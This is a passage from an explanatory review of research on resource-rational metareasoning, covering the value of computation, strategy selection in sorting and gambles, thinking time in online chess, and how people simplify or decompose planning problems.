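| The sauce is +3 | 10 | 10.8 | Check the side dish |
| The sauce is −3 | 10 | 9.8 | Stop and order A |

We fill in the table from the bottom. If the sauce is +3, checking the side dish leads to a meal worth 12 or 10, which averages 11, or 10.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the check. If the sauce is −3, B cannot beat A and another check would only lose 0.2, so it is better to stop and choose A, worth 10. The first check is therefore worth $-0.2 + (10.8 + 10)/2 = 10.2$, and its value of computation is 0.2.

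Hay and colleagues use this framework to show that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing everything about B would be worth 0.5 points and each check costs 0.2, so the customer should make no more than 2.5 checks on average. She makes 1.5. But the limit applies only to the average. Suppose someone is comparing a known option with one that is either somewhat better or somewhat worse, and each simulation of the uncertain option gives a noisy hint. A good hint followed by a bad one returns her to the belief she started from. If a simulation was worth its cost at the start, another is worth its cost now, however many she has already run. The total cost of her simulations can therefore exceed what the decision was worth, even if she made no mistake at any step.

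All this assumes that the thinker knows how the world works and only has to work out what follows. In a new situation, she may not know what her actions will do. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) extends the framework to such cases by having the agent learn the rewards and the chances of moving between states in the underlying problem as it goes along.

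### Learning a policy for choosing computations

A metalevel MDP can be enormous even when the underlying problem is small. One route-planning game that psychologists use has 17 locations, but the metalevel MDP for planning in it has more than four billion belief states. Solving an MDP this large exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers look for approximate policies.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues had a computer learn one from practice. Their method rests on the observation that the benefit of starting to think lies between two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate. The lower one is the benefit of making a single computation and then stopping, $\text{VOI}_1$. The upper one is the benefit of knowing everything, $\text{VPI}$. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted mixture of the two, minus a multiple of the cost:

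$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} - w_3\,\text{cost}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

For larger problems, the estimate also includes the benefit of knowing everything about only what the computation concerns. The computer tries different weights on many simulated decisions and keeps those that earn the most after costs. In the sauce and side dish example, $\text{VOI}_1$ is 0 at the start and $\text{VPI}$ is 0.5. A learner that put all the weight on $\text{VPI}$ and counted the cost of a check 1.5 times would get 0.5 minus 1.5 times the cost, which is exactly right.

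Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, in which an agent decides when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the best possible one. It beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average in cases where more than one observation was worth making. The best weights depended on the penalty for each computation. The value of perfect information mattered most when the penalty was small, because many more computations were likely to follow, while the one-step value was enough when the penalty was large. A policy learned under one penalty may therefore perform badly under another, even if the problem is otherwise the same.

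The method's running time also rises exponentially with the number of locations in a planning problem, as Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*. They split the problem in two, so that the computer learns one policy for choosing a destination and another for planning the way there. This made much larger problems manageable, and people taught the resulting strategies planned better in tasks of up to eight steps.

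*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) describes an algorithm that turns learned policies from tables of numbers into flowcharts. In the experiments, people who received the flowcharts planned better, and a flowchart helped more than practice with feedback. Advice about what to compute can thus be short enough for a person to remember and follow, at least for three-step problems like those tested.

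### What people compute when they plan a route

Psychologists cannot see the steps of someone's planning, and many different series of steps lead to the same choice. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) made the steps observable by having people click for information they would otherwise have thought about. Participants moved a spider through a web in which every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on locations to reveal the amounts, with a three-second delay for each click. Each click represents one computation, and the delay represents its cost. In the first experiment, participants could click only on locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed.

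The researchers compared the clicks with several kinds of model. One solved the metalevel MDP exactly, with the cost of a click fitted to each participant. Others used the one-step rule or clicked at random. Another 48 combined three classic search orders with various ways of ending the search early, such as stopping at the first path that is good enough.

People did well, earning 0.92 points per round less than the maximum possible with the same number of clicks and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They mostly followed up whichever path looked best so far, as the optimal model does in this web. The optimal model best described 45 of the 95 participants. A simpler model that always follows the best-looking path described another 41 better. Because the simpler model earns nearly as much as the optimal one, this experiment provides little evidence about whether people had a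 fixed habit or were adapting to the task.

The second experiment separated these possibilities by changing where the large amounts lay:

| Location of the large gains and losses | Efficient way to search |
|---|---|
| At the first step of each path | Look at every first step before going deeper |
| Anywhere | Follow the path that looks best so far |
| At the last step of each path | Follow one path to its end before starting another |

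Participants searched efficiently in all three settings. No single simple strategy matched them in all three, although in the middle setting a simple strategy with a good stopping rule predicted individual clicks better than the optimal model. In the third experiment, people could click anywhere, and those whose large amounts were at the end usually began there and worked backwards. The one-step rule did poorly throughout, both in earning points and predicting what people did.

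People departed from the optimum in regular ways. They gave too little weight to how far the best path was ahead of the next best when deciding whether to stop. They also preferred to search forwards from the start. When large amounts could be anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a location they had already revealed, against 75.5% for the optimal model. In a fourth experiment, in which people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, the optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers added this forward preference.

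The forward preference put participants at little disadvantage, and nothing in the task encouraged it. The researchers suggest that people brought it from everyday planning, where they often cannot know which places are reachable without first working out how to get there. If so, people adapt what they compute to a new problem but start from a way of computing that suited earlier ones.

However, the experiments made planning easier than it usually is. The revealed amounts stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them, and the result of every move was certain. Participants also learned beforehand what amounts to expect, saw examples and practised. The experiments therefore show that people can learn to choose computations well in a small, well-explained problem. It remains unclear how they learn this within minutes when there are billions of possible belief states.

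### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players choose how long to think without being told the odds. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess, with 519 million moves in all. They left out the opening moves, which players often prepare in advance.

To measure the benefit of thinking in each position, they used the chess program Stockfish. They took the move it prefers after looking one move deep as a stand-in for what a player would do without thinking. They then used a search 15 deep, at which Stockfish plays better than grandmasters, to judge how much worse that move was than the best one:

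$$\Delta U = U_{15}(m_{\text{best}}) - U_{15}(m_{\text{quick}})$$

$U_{15}$ is the chance of winning according to the deep search, ignoring the clock. If the quick move is already the best one, the benefit is zero, just as it was when B could only be worth 0 or 8.

Chess players thought for longer where thinking would help more. In games with 60 seconds per player, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer when the benefit of thinking was 0.4 than when it was zero. In games with 600 seconds, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. The link was modestly stronger among higher-rated players, and this held up when the researchers replaced the quick Stockfish move with the move of a program that imitates weaker players. The study compared players of different strength and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from learning to use time well.

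A player can't know the true benefit before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and the quick judgement of them is unreliable. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than true benefit did. Even when the quick move was the best, players took longer if they had reason to doubt it. But the researchers measured the unreliability of the quick judgement by comparing it with the deep search, which the player has not done. A player would have to estimate it in some other way, perhaps from features that made earlier positions tricky.

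The study is unusual in measuring the cost of thinking as well as the benefit. For each amount of time left and each degree of advantage, the researchers counted how often players went on to win. Using up a few seconds did little harm when there was plenty of time left and much more when there was little, and the harm grew faster than the time spent. A cost with this shape is

$$\text{cost} = a\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k}, \qquad k > 1$$

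where $t$ is the time spent on the move, $T$ is the time left on the clock and $a$ is a constant. The longest time worth spending for a benefit $\Delta U$ is then $T(\Delta U / a)^{1/k}$. If $k$ is 2, a benefit four times as large justifies only twice as much thinking. Players' thinking times levelled off in this way as the benefit rose, and were longer in games with more time.

Players used the clock less exactly within a game. The best policy is to speed up steadily as time runs out, but players were slowest in the middle of their time and faster at the start and end. They also moved at different speeds in different kinds of game, even with the same time left and the same benefit at stake. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may store a typical thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it. That would save them from weighing the clock at every move but would lead to some errors.

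The levelling off has other possible explanations. In many tasks, people's response times rise more and more slowly as a choice gets harder, whatever the cost of time. And because nobody assigned the positions at random, players may slow down because of some feature that goes along with a high benefit, such as a complicated board. A player who followed the rule "think longer when the position is messy" would look much like one who estimated the value of computation. The rule may be good enough for everyday purposes, but the two players would behave differently in a position that looks messy but has one obvious move.

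### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time, so one could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Working out the best amount takes effort, so she also has to choose how to work it out. Choosing a method takes effort too, so she has to choose how to choose a method, and each new level seems to improve on the last for the same reason.

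Some theorists accept the hierarchy and try to prove that it converges. Lipman showed that the ever-larger problems can converge on a final one that already includes every way of deliberating about it. Mongin looked for conditions under which deliberating at higher levels eventually always leads to the same act. Thorstad objects that these endless hierarchies bear little resemblance to the problem facing a person with limited resources. Each level takes more resources to solve than the one below, and higher levels soon add almost nothing. In one of Mongin's results, a solution exists only if the person's method leads to the same act whatever the state of the world, which would make deliberation pointless.

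Cognitive scientists usually reply that people choose computations using a policy they have learned from past problems, which takes little effort to apply, rather than working out the value of each computation at the time. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality has the same structure, because it is a standard for choosing which program to run, and the program need not calculate whether each of its steps is worth the time. The policy that a computer learned in Callaway, Gul and colleagues' work chooses a computation using only a few quick estimates and a weighted sum. In the tornado problem, the better decisions made up for the time spent choosing computations.

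A learned policy can be good even though it will sometimes choose badly. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They relied on a quick method when they should have calculated. But someone who never made this mistake would have to distrust every quick answer, and would waste a great deal of effort on questions where the quick answer was right.

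Learning the policy still takes computation. To set the weights for the yes-or-no problem, the computer tried 500 combinations and tested each on 2,500 simulated decisions, or 1.25 million in total. That much computation can be worthwhile if the policy is then used for many later decisions. A person who faces an unfamiliar problem once has not had that much practice. She has to use a policy from other problems, so she needs some way to tell which of them the new one resembles.

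People may also do more evaluation on the spot than the reply allows. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration of learned and online metareasoning* (Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum, 2025), people played a video game in which they crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about the order of colours. Players soon found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, and switched when the game changed to favour another strategy. A model that combined learned strategies with a limited amount of fresh evaluation matched their behaviour better than one that relied on learning from rewards alone. If people work this way, the regress stops because they cut the evaluation short, and they could still have learned how much evaluation to do.

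## How people learn which strategy suits which kind of problem

Suppose the customer has never read a menu of more than 20 dishes and is now given one with 60. At other restaurants she has sometimes compared every dish and sometimes just ordered something spicy. A full cost-benefit analysis of both strategies would probably take longer than reading the menu. She could use whichever strategy has worked better on average, but her average comes from short menus. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will work on a particular problem from features they can see before they start.

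### Predicting reward and running time

Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, sets out the model in detail. Each strategy $s$ has two sets of weights, one for predicting the reward it will bring and one for predicting how long it will take. When a problem with features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ comes up, the person estimates the value of using each strategy:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(s) = \sum_{k} w^{(R)}_{k,s} f_k \;-\; \gamma \sum_{k} w^{(T)}_{k,s} f_k$$

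The first sum is the predicted reward and the second is the predicted time. $\gamma$ is the value of a unit of time, which the person estimates from how much reward she has been earning per minute. She uses the strategy with the highest estimate, observes the reward and the time it took, and adjusts that strategy's weights by Bayesian regression. She also learns which features to include.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the customer has learned that comparing every dish leads to a meal worth 8 points and takes half a minute per dish, while the rule of ordering something spicy leads to a meal worth 6.5 points and takes one minute in total. Each minute spent choosing subtracts 0.1 points. With 12 dishes on the menu, comparing yields 7.4 points and the rule yields 6.4, so she should compare. With 60 dishes, comparing yields only 5 points, so she should use the rule. She should switch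 at 32 dishes, where the two strategies yield the same, even though she has never seen a menu of that length. If she later finds that comparing takes only 0.4 minutes per dish, the switching point moves to 40 dishes.

A person who always used the strategy with the highest estimate might never discover that a neglected one was better. The model therefore draws each weight at random from the values that still seem plausible, and chooses as though those were the true weights. The estimate for a familiar strategy varies little between draws. A strategy the person has tried only twice will sometimes get a high estimate, which can lead them to try it again.

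Choosing a strategy this way takes little computation when a problem arrives. Lieder suggests that a small neural network could add up the problem's features and pick the best strategy within a fraction of a second, which would avoid the regress of deciding how to decide.

The model generalises because the weights apply to any problem with the same features. The customer does not have to remember a particular restaurant, or match the parts of an old problem to those of the new one, as she would when reasoning by analogy. If the number of dishes is the only feature, a Thai menu and a Polish menu of the same length get the same estimates.

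Several older models don't learn to tell problems apart. SSL and RELACS learn which strategy works best on average in an environment. SCADS links strategies to types of problem, but someone has to specify the types beforehand. If each new problem differs a little from all earlier ones, an average is too coarse, and learning about each problem separately doesn't help with the next one.

### Choosing how to sort a list

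Lieder tested the model with two ways of sorting numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines small ordered lists into larger ones. In pilot experiments with 200 people, he measured how long each comparison and each move took, and fitted a formula for the running time of each strategy. For the textbook versions of these procedures, the formulas give about 17 minutes for cocktail sort and 7 minutes for merge sort to sort 64 numbers that start in exactly reverse order. If only one neighbouring pair is out of place, cocktail sort would take about 44 seconds and merge sort would still take 7 minutes.

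In the main experiment, 100 people practised both strategies on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers. They then saw 18 new lists and chose a strategy for each, knowing they would have to sort one of these lists with the strategy they had chosen for it. The long lists in this new set had 49 to 64 numbers, more than any practice list.

| New lists | Better strategy | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
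| Long, nearly in reverse order | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 27% |

Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often on lists where it was the better strategy than on lists where it was the worse one. The model produced this pattern in 70.5% of simulations. SSL, RELACS and the standard versions of SCADS did not reproduce it, whether they learned from correct answers, correct answers with a deduction for time, or reward per second. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so relying on average performance was misleading.

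The comparison favours the new model less strongly than this suggests. Lieder had simulated many possible experiments and picked one in which the models disagreed. That is a sensible way to separate them, but it provides little evidence of how often the older models fail elsewhere. One version of SCADS also produced the human pattern in 59% of simulations once he gave it categories made for the task, such as "long and inverted", and a reward that accounted for time. He also supplied his own model's two basic features, the length of the list and how many numbers in it are larger than the one after them. When he removed the features, or left running time out of the model's choices, it no longer matched people's choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use features and running time, but weaker evidence about how they learn to use them.

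People also chose significantly better than the model did, perhaps because they understood something about the procedures that the model could not capture. Anyone who has moved numbers one place at a time can see that a long reversed list will need many swaps, without first learning a statistical relation between a list's order and sorting time.

### Learning in other tasks

The model also fits the way people choose between gambles. In 1988, Payne and colleagues gave people four kinds of choice in random order, with or without a 15-second limit, and with outcomes either about equally likely or very unequal in probability. One strategy is to calculate the expected value of every gamble. A much quicker one is to compare the gambles only on the most probable outcome, which works well when that outcome is far more likely than the rest. People switched strategies as soon as the kind of problem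 changed, which a single running average for each strategy cannot explain. To match people in the sorting task, the model did not need to try out uncertain strategies or predict reward and time separately, but it needed to do both in the other tasks Lieder simulated.

Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* reports that the same model accounts for some of the changes in how children do mental arithmetic. It also describes experiments in which people who at first thought too little or too much learned to correct this. The approach has had some success outside psychology too. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) used an early version to choose sorting algorithms for a computer, and it outperformed existing methods.

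But the model starts with a set of strategies the person already has. In later work, Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths found that people discover and refine strategies through a similar process of learning from reward. Lieder and his colleagues also had a computer search for good strategies in a game with several bets. When one outcome was much more likely than the others and little money was at stake, the computer found a strategy that researchers had not described before. A person using it checks what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and takes the first one that pays enough. In one version of the game, checking a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, the highest payoff was 25 cents, and "enough" was about 16 cents. People used this strategy very often in the settings where it was best. But across several settings, their decisions were on average at most 88% as good as they could have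 been, after accounting for the cost of thinking.

Strategies that people learn with help can carry over to new problems too. Lieder built a computer tutor that gave people feedback on how they planned. Practice with it improved their planning more than practice without feedback, and the benefit transferred to harder problems in unfamiliar, more complex environments. It is hard to tell from these results whether people recognised features of the new problems, remembered a particular practice problem, or had learned a procedure that works on many problems.

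### When there are too many strategies to learn about

Learning from past use becomes difficult when there are many possible strategies. In the tile-crossing game of Mills and colleagues, for example, a player might step only on red tiles. If the game had six colours, she could choose any of 63 combinations of colours to step on, and other strategies could depend on where the tiles are. She could not try them all often enough to learn how well each one works.

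Fresh evaluation fills this gap in Mills and colleagues' model, and the amount of it varies with the situation. For example, a player who has done well on red tiles might imagine a few crossings on blue ones and stop once blue looks clearly better or worse.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when the game changes. If red tiles become a poor choice, a player who relies only on past rewards will keep using them until enough bad results have accumulated, and she has no results for strategies she has never used. A player who can evaluate strategies on the spot may find a good replacement before trying it. The combined model better fitted the switches players actually made.

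This is evidence against learning from rewards alone, but people could still be using learned features. A player could switch strategies at once if the change came with a visible sign that had accompanied it before. Players could also use the features to pick a few strategies worth evaluating. Sorting is a much easier case for pure learning, since there were only two strategies and everyone had practised both. Even there, some people may have imagined the first few swaps before choosing, which would help explain why they did better than Lieder's model.

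### How many ways of thinking a mind should have

Having more strategies lets a person match more problems well, but it makes choosing between them harder. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, find that the number of "cognitive systems", or ways of reaching a decision, that best balances these two effects depends on how much problems vary and how difficult it is to decide which system to use.

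In this invented example, easy, medium and hard problems are equally common. The table gives the value of each system's decisions minus a penalty for the computation it uses.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Slow | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5.67 |

A mind with only one system should have the intermediate one. The best pair is the fast and slow systems, which average 7.33 points if the mind always uses the better of the two. All three average 7.67. Suppose that having to choose among systems subtracts $c$ points from the average for each system beyond the first. Three systems are then best if $c$ is below 0.33, two if it is between 0.33 and 1.33, and one if it is higher. If every problem were of medium difficulty, the intermediate system would be enough for any $c$.

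The best pair in this example leaves out the best single system, because two systems are most useful when they are good at different things. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, found a similar division both in a single choice between two options and in planning in a Markov decision process. Whenever having two systems was best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. This resembles the division between intuitive "System 1" and deliberate "System 2". Moskovitz and colleagues arrived at a similar pair from the pressure to compress, so finding two systems in people would not by itself show which explanation is right.

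This result is also in some tension with Lieder and Griffiths's model. If a neural network can pick a strategy within a fraction of a second, choosing uses few resources and people should have many strategies, as the research on gambles suggests they do. Perhaps learning strategies uses more resources than choosing between them. Each added strategy needs its own weights, and a person has to use it on enough problems to learn them. "System 2" may also be a name for many slow strategies, in which case people could first decide whether to deliberate and then decide how.

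### Where features and analogy give different answers

A list with the numbers 33 to 64 followed by 1 to 32 would help to separate learned features from analogy. Only one number in it is larger than the next. It therefore matches a sorted list of 64 numbers with one neighbouring pair swapped on both of Lieder's features, so his model would give the two lists the same estimates and favour cocktail sort for both. But sorting the first list by swapping neighbours takes 1,024 swaps, because every number in its first half has to pass every number in its second. His timing formulas give about 12 minutes for cocktail sort and about 7 for merge sort.

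Someone given a list made of two ordered halves might choose merge sort by analogy, because the last stage of merge sort also begins with two ordered halves. None of Lieder's test lists resembled this. A person could also reach the right answer by imagining a few swaps, so to test for analogy, an experimenter would need to compare people who had recently solved a problem with the same structure to people who had not. It would help if the earlier problem looked quite different, such as restoring a cut deck of cards to its original order.

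The result would still depend on what counts as a feature. "Number larger than the next" is already a relation between two items, and a modeller who added "two ordered halves" to the list of features would get the right choice without any analogy. The accounts then differ mainly in how much experience the learner needs. A person who learns by regression must have used the strategies on several problems that vary in the new feature, whereas a person who reasons by analogy can choose after seeing a single solved example. Reminding her of that example should also change her choice if she is reasoning by analogy, but should make little difference if her regression weights already summarise hundreds of cases.

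## How people leave details out of their model of a problem

Any strategy takes less time on a smaller problem. The commuter who chose between walking and taking the train had only three states to consider. If she also kept track of whether it was raining, each state would split in two, and ten such yes-or-no details would turn her 3 states into 3,072. If she plans by going through every state, doubling her speed offsets only one of those details. She can often save more time by dropping details that would not change her choice than by searching cleverly with all of them included, but she first has to know which details those are.

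### The frame problem

Almost anything the commuter knows could turn out to matter. A football match might fill the trains, or a colleague's birthday might give her a reason to walk past the bakery. She can't check everything she knows for relevance, because that would take longer than the walk. Any reasoner who knows a great deal has to find what is relevant to the task without examining the rest, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem.

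Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat this as a choice between models of different sizes. They assume that a person's knowledge of causes forms one very large model, and that she answers each question with a submodel that leaves out some of the variables. The best submodel is

$$\tilde{P} = \arg\min_{P^{*}} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^{*}) + c(P^{*}) \Big]$$

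Here $P$ is the full model's set of probabilities for the possible answers, and $P^{*}$ is the submodel's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures in bits how far $P^{*}$ departs from $P$, and $c(P^{*})$ is the cost of using the submodel.

In one example, a forecaster infers air pressure from sun and cloud. Because pressure tends to persist, every past day provides some evidence about tomorrow, so the full model includes infinitely many past days. When the penalty for including a day is equivalent to losing 0.02 bits, the best submodel contains at most three days in every case calculated.

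In another example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, which suggests that she has her bicycle with her, but she may be wearing them because she lost her usual gloves. With one set of numbers, the full model gives a probability of 0.67 that she has the bicycle, and a submodel that ignores the possibility of lost gloves gives 0.96. This error need not lead to a worse decision. Someone who always bets on the more probable answer will bet on the bicycle under either model. Someone who chooses each answer with the probability the model gives it will be right about 66% of the time with the submodel and 56% with the full model, because the exaggerated probability leads them to pick the likelier answer more often.

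Fernbach and colleagues found that people ignore alternative causes mostly when predicting an effect from a cause, and much less when inferring a cause from an effect (diagnosis). Icard and Goodman calculate that if the effect has a 1% chance of happening by itself, ignoring an alternative loses 0.36 bits on average in prediction and 1.74 in diagnosis. People therefore seem to simplify where it does less harm. However, this calculation assumes that people work out the probabilities fairly accurately. For someone who guesses from a single random sample, leaving out the alternative does more harm in prediction. Fernbach and Rehder also found that people ignore alternatives even where this leads to gross errors. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may fit their models to the general kind of question, such as prediction or diagnosis, rather than to each question.

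Their formula also compares every submodel with the full model, which the person is trying to avoid using. They call this a "god's eye" point of view and leave open how the mind selects the right submodel when a question comes up.

### The value of a construal

When someone is planning, a detail matters if leaving it out would lead her to a worse plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use this to define the value of a construal, which is the simplified model of a situation that a person builds in order to plan in it. They treat a construal $c$ as a selection from the cause-and-effect relationships in the situation, such as "walking into the couch stops you". Its value is

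$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

$\pi_c$ is the plan that would be best if the construal were accurate. $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan turns out in the real situation, and $C(c)$ is the number of relationships the person has to hold in mind. Forgetting the couch doesn't make her plan turn out worse if the plan never takes her near it.

Suppose a maze has two routes to the goal, one of 6 steps and one of 8. Obstacle A blocks the short route after 4 steps. Obstacle B is in a corner that neither route passes through. A person loses 1 point for each step she takes and 1 point for each obstacle she holds in mind. If she runs into an obstacle she left out, she walks back to the start and takes the other route.

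| Obstacles in the construal | Planned route | Steps she really takes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 | −16 |
| A | Long | 8 | −9 |
| B | Short | 16 | −17 |
| A and B | Long | 8 | −10 |

The best construal contains only A. Leaving out B makes no difference to her route and saves her a point. Leaving out A as well would be worthwhile only if holding an obstacle in mind subtracted more than 8 points. Omitting A would be even worse in Ho and colleagues' basic model, where the planner does not turn back and keeps pushing against an obstacle she left out. A belongs in the construal even though she never goes near it on the long route. Researchers can therefore test the theory by checking whether people remember A, which they should forget if they notice obstacles only because they pass them.

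### What people notice and remember in a maze

Ho and colleagues had people move a dot through small mazes, each with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and a new arrangement of obstacles. Each maze in the first set had seven obstacles, which makes 128 possible construals. The researchers calculated the value of every construal and used these values to predict how likely people were to have each obstacle in mind. They registered their predictions in advance and analysed data from 825 people.

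| Task | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay visible | 161 | How aware people said they were of each obstacle |
| Obstacles vanish after the first step | 162 | The same |
| Obstacles vanish, and some important ones are far from the best path | 156 | Awareness for half the people; for the others, memory of where each obstacle was, and confidence |
| Obstacles appear only under the mouse pointer | 167 | Which obstacles people uncovered, and for how long |
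| The same, with the mazes from the third task | 179 | The same |

The value-guided model predicted people's responses on every measure. People tended to remember important obstacles, even those far from the path they took.

People could remember an obstacle just from looking at the maze or moving through it, without any planning. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the same mazes to new participants for the same length of time, but had them watch for a red dot instead of planning a route. Others followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the path an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to predict the planners' memory after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered.

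The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors. Some measured how often a standard search program would run into each obstacle, and others the obstacle's distance from landmarks such as the start or the goal. In the test of memory for location, removing the value-guided prediction from a combined model worsened the fit by 112 points on a standard scale, while removing any other predictor worsened it by 6 at most. But in the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path people had walked mattered about twice as much as the value-guided prediction. People could see the obstacles while moving, so their reports probably reflected walking as well as planning.

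People may also have habits of attention that the formula does not include. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds these habits to the choice of construal and tries to infer them from behaviour, including behaviour in a driving simulator. A driver who wants to overtake should think about the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore a parked one. If she regularly overlooks something relevant, an observer might be able to infer this from how she drives.

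### Splitting a task into subtasks

People can also make planning easier by keeping all the details but dividing the task. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office, a route she rarely takes. She knows the way to her usual café, which is close to the post office, so she plans to go to the café first. The walk may be slightly longer, but it is easier to plan.

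Setting a subgoal can greatly reduce how much a planner has to search. Suppose a planner on an open grid examines every location in order of distance until she reaches the goal. If the goal is 10 steps away, she may examine up to 221 locations. If she first plans to a point halfway and then plans onwards from there, each search covers up to 61 locations, or 122 in all. Whether a subgoal helps depends on how she searches. If she wanders at random, having to visit the halfway point only makes the trip longer, because she might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through it.

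Correa and colleagues score each leg of a journey by adding the number of steps to the running time of the search, and a lower score is better. They assume that a person uses the same set of subgoals for every trip in an environment, so the best set has the lowest average total score over all the trips she might make. A good subgoal can therefore help on a trip she has never made.

The researchers compared this theory with others on all 11,117 connected networks of eight locations, and tested people on 30 networks drawn at random from those that allowed enough long trips. They analysed data from 806 people, who each made 30 longer trips through one network. People saw only the connections from their current location, although a full map appeared now and then. They also made 30 one-step trips, chosen to avoid sending them to the most useful locations much more often than to the others. The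 researchers then asked them which location they would pass through or set as a subgoal on various trips.

A version of the theory in which people search to gradually increasing depths predicted the answers better than two rival theories. In one rival, people look for clusters of closely connected locations. In the other, proposed by Solway and colleagues, they split the task in whatever way gives the shortest description of the solutions. This is some evidence that people choose subgoals to make planning easier and not just to compress what they know. But the rival theories divide a network into regions, so the researchers had to decide how to turn boundaries between regions into subgoals, which may have put those theories at a disadvantage.

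The best predictor was a simpler measure called betweenness centrality, which is how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. It usually picks out the same subgoals as the planning-cost theory and takes far less computation. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a heuristic, but they admit that it still requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations, which participants were probably not doing.

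The evidence that people used the subgoals they named is modest. When several shortest paths were available, people took one through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those paths at random. The questions about subgoals came some minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the connection between people's answers and their paths.

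### Isaac Davis's criticism

In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, the psychologist Isaac Davis argues that most resource-rational research starts too late, with a model of the problem already in place. Researchers then work out the ideal solution and look for the best way to approximate it with limited resources. This may show why a certain bias would be reasonable, but it does not explain how people came to represent the problem that way, or how they form a representation when they enter a new environment.

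Davis illustrates the choice with an observer trying to predict where a shopper will go next. The observer could memorise the shopper's usual paths. Each prediction would then take a single step, but she would need to store many paths, and they would be useless in another shop. Or she could represent what the shopper wants. If there are three things the shopper may be looking for, and ten possibilities for each, an exact prediction means considering 1,000 combinations. But knowing that someone likes hamburgers helps to predict what he will do in both a supermarket and an airport. So a representation that takes more work for a single prediction can generalise better.

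To account for this, Davis proposes valuing a representation $r$ over all the tasks $t$ that a person may face:

$$EU(r) = \sum_t P(t)\,U(r,t) - C_{\text{mem}}(r) - C_{\text{learn}}(r)$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of task $t$, and $U(r,t)$ is the benefit of using representation $r$ for that task with the best available procedure, minus the cost of the computation. The other terms are the costs of storing and learning the representation. Davis points out two problems with his proposal. People do not know which tasks they will face, and finding the best representation may take far more computation than doing any of the tasks. If so, it is unclear how the formula could explain what a person with limited resources does.

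Construal models answer part of this criticism. In Ho and colleagues' theory, a person chooses a new representation for each maze. Correa and colleagues go further by averaging over many tasks, and Davis cites their work as an example of the idea that the mind forms representations that make a problem easy to solve. But Davis wants a theory of how people choose a representation together with the procedure for using it, and each version of Correa and colleagues' theory takes the search procedure as given. In both theories, the researchers also supply the elements of the representation. A person in one of the mazes has to decide which obstacles to ignore, but she doesn't have to discover that obstacles exist or that they block her way. Neither theory includes the effort of learning this. Ho and colleagues also leave aside how people find a good construal. Their calculation makes a plan for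 each of the 128 construals of a maze, although a single plan that included every obstacle would have solved it.

### Building the model while planning

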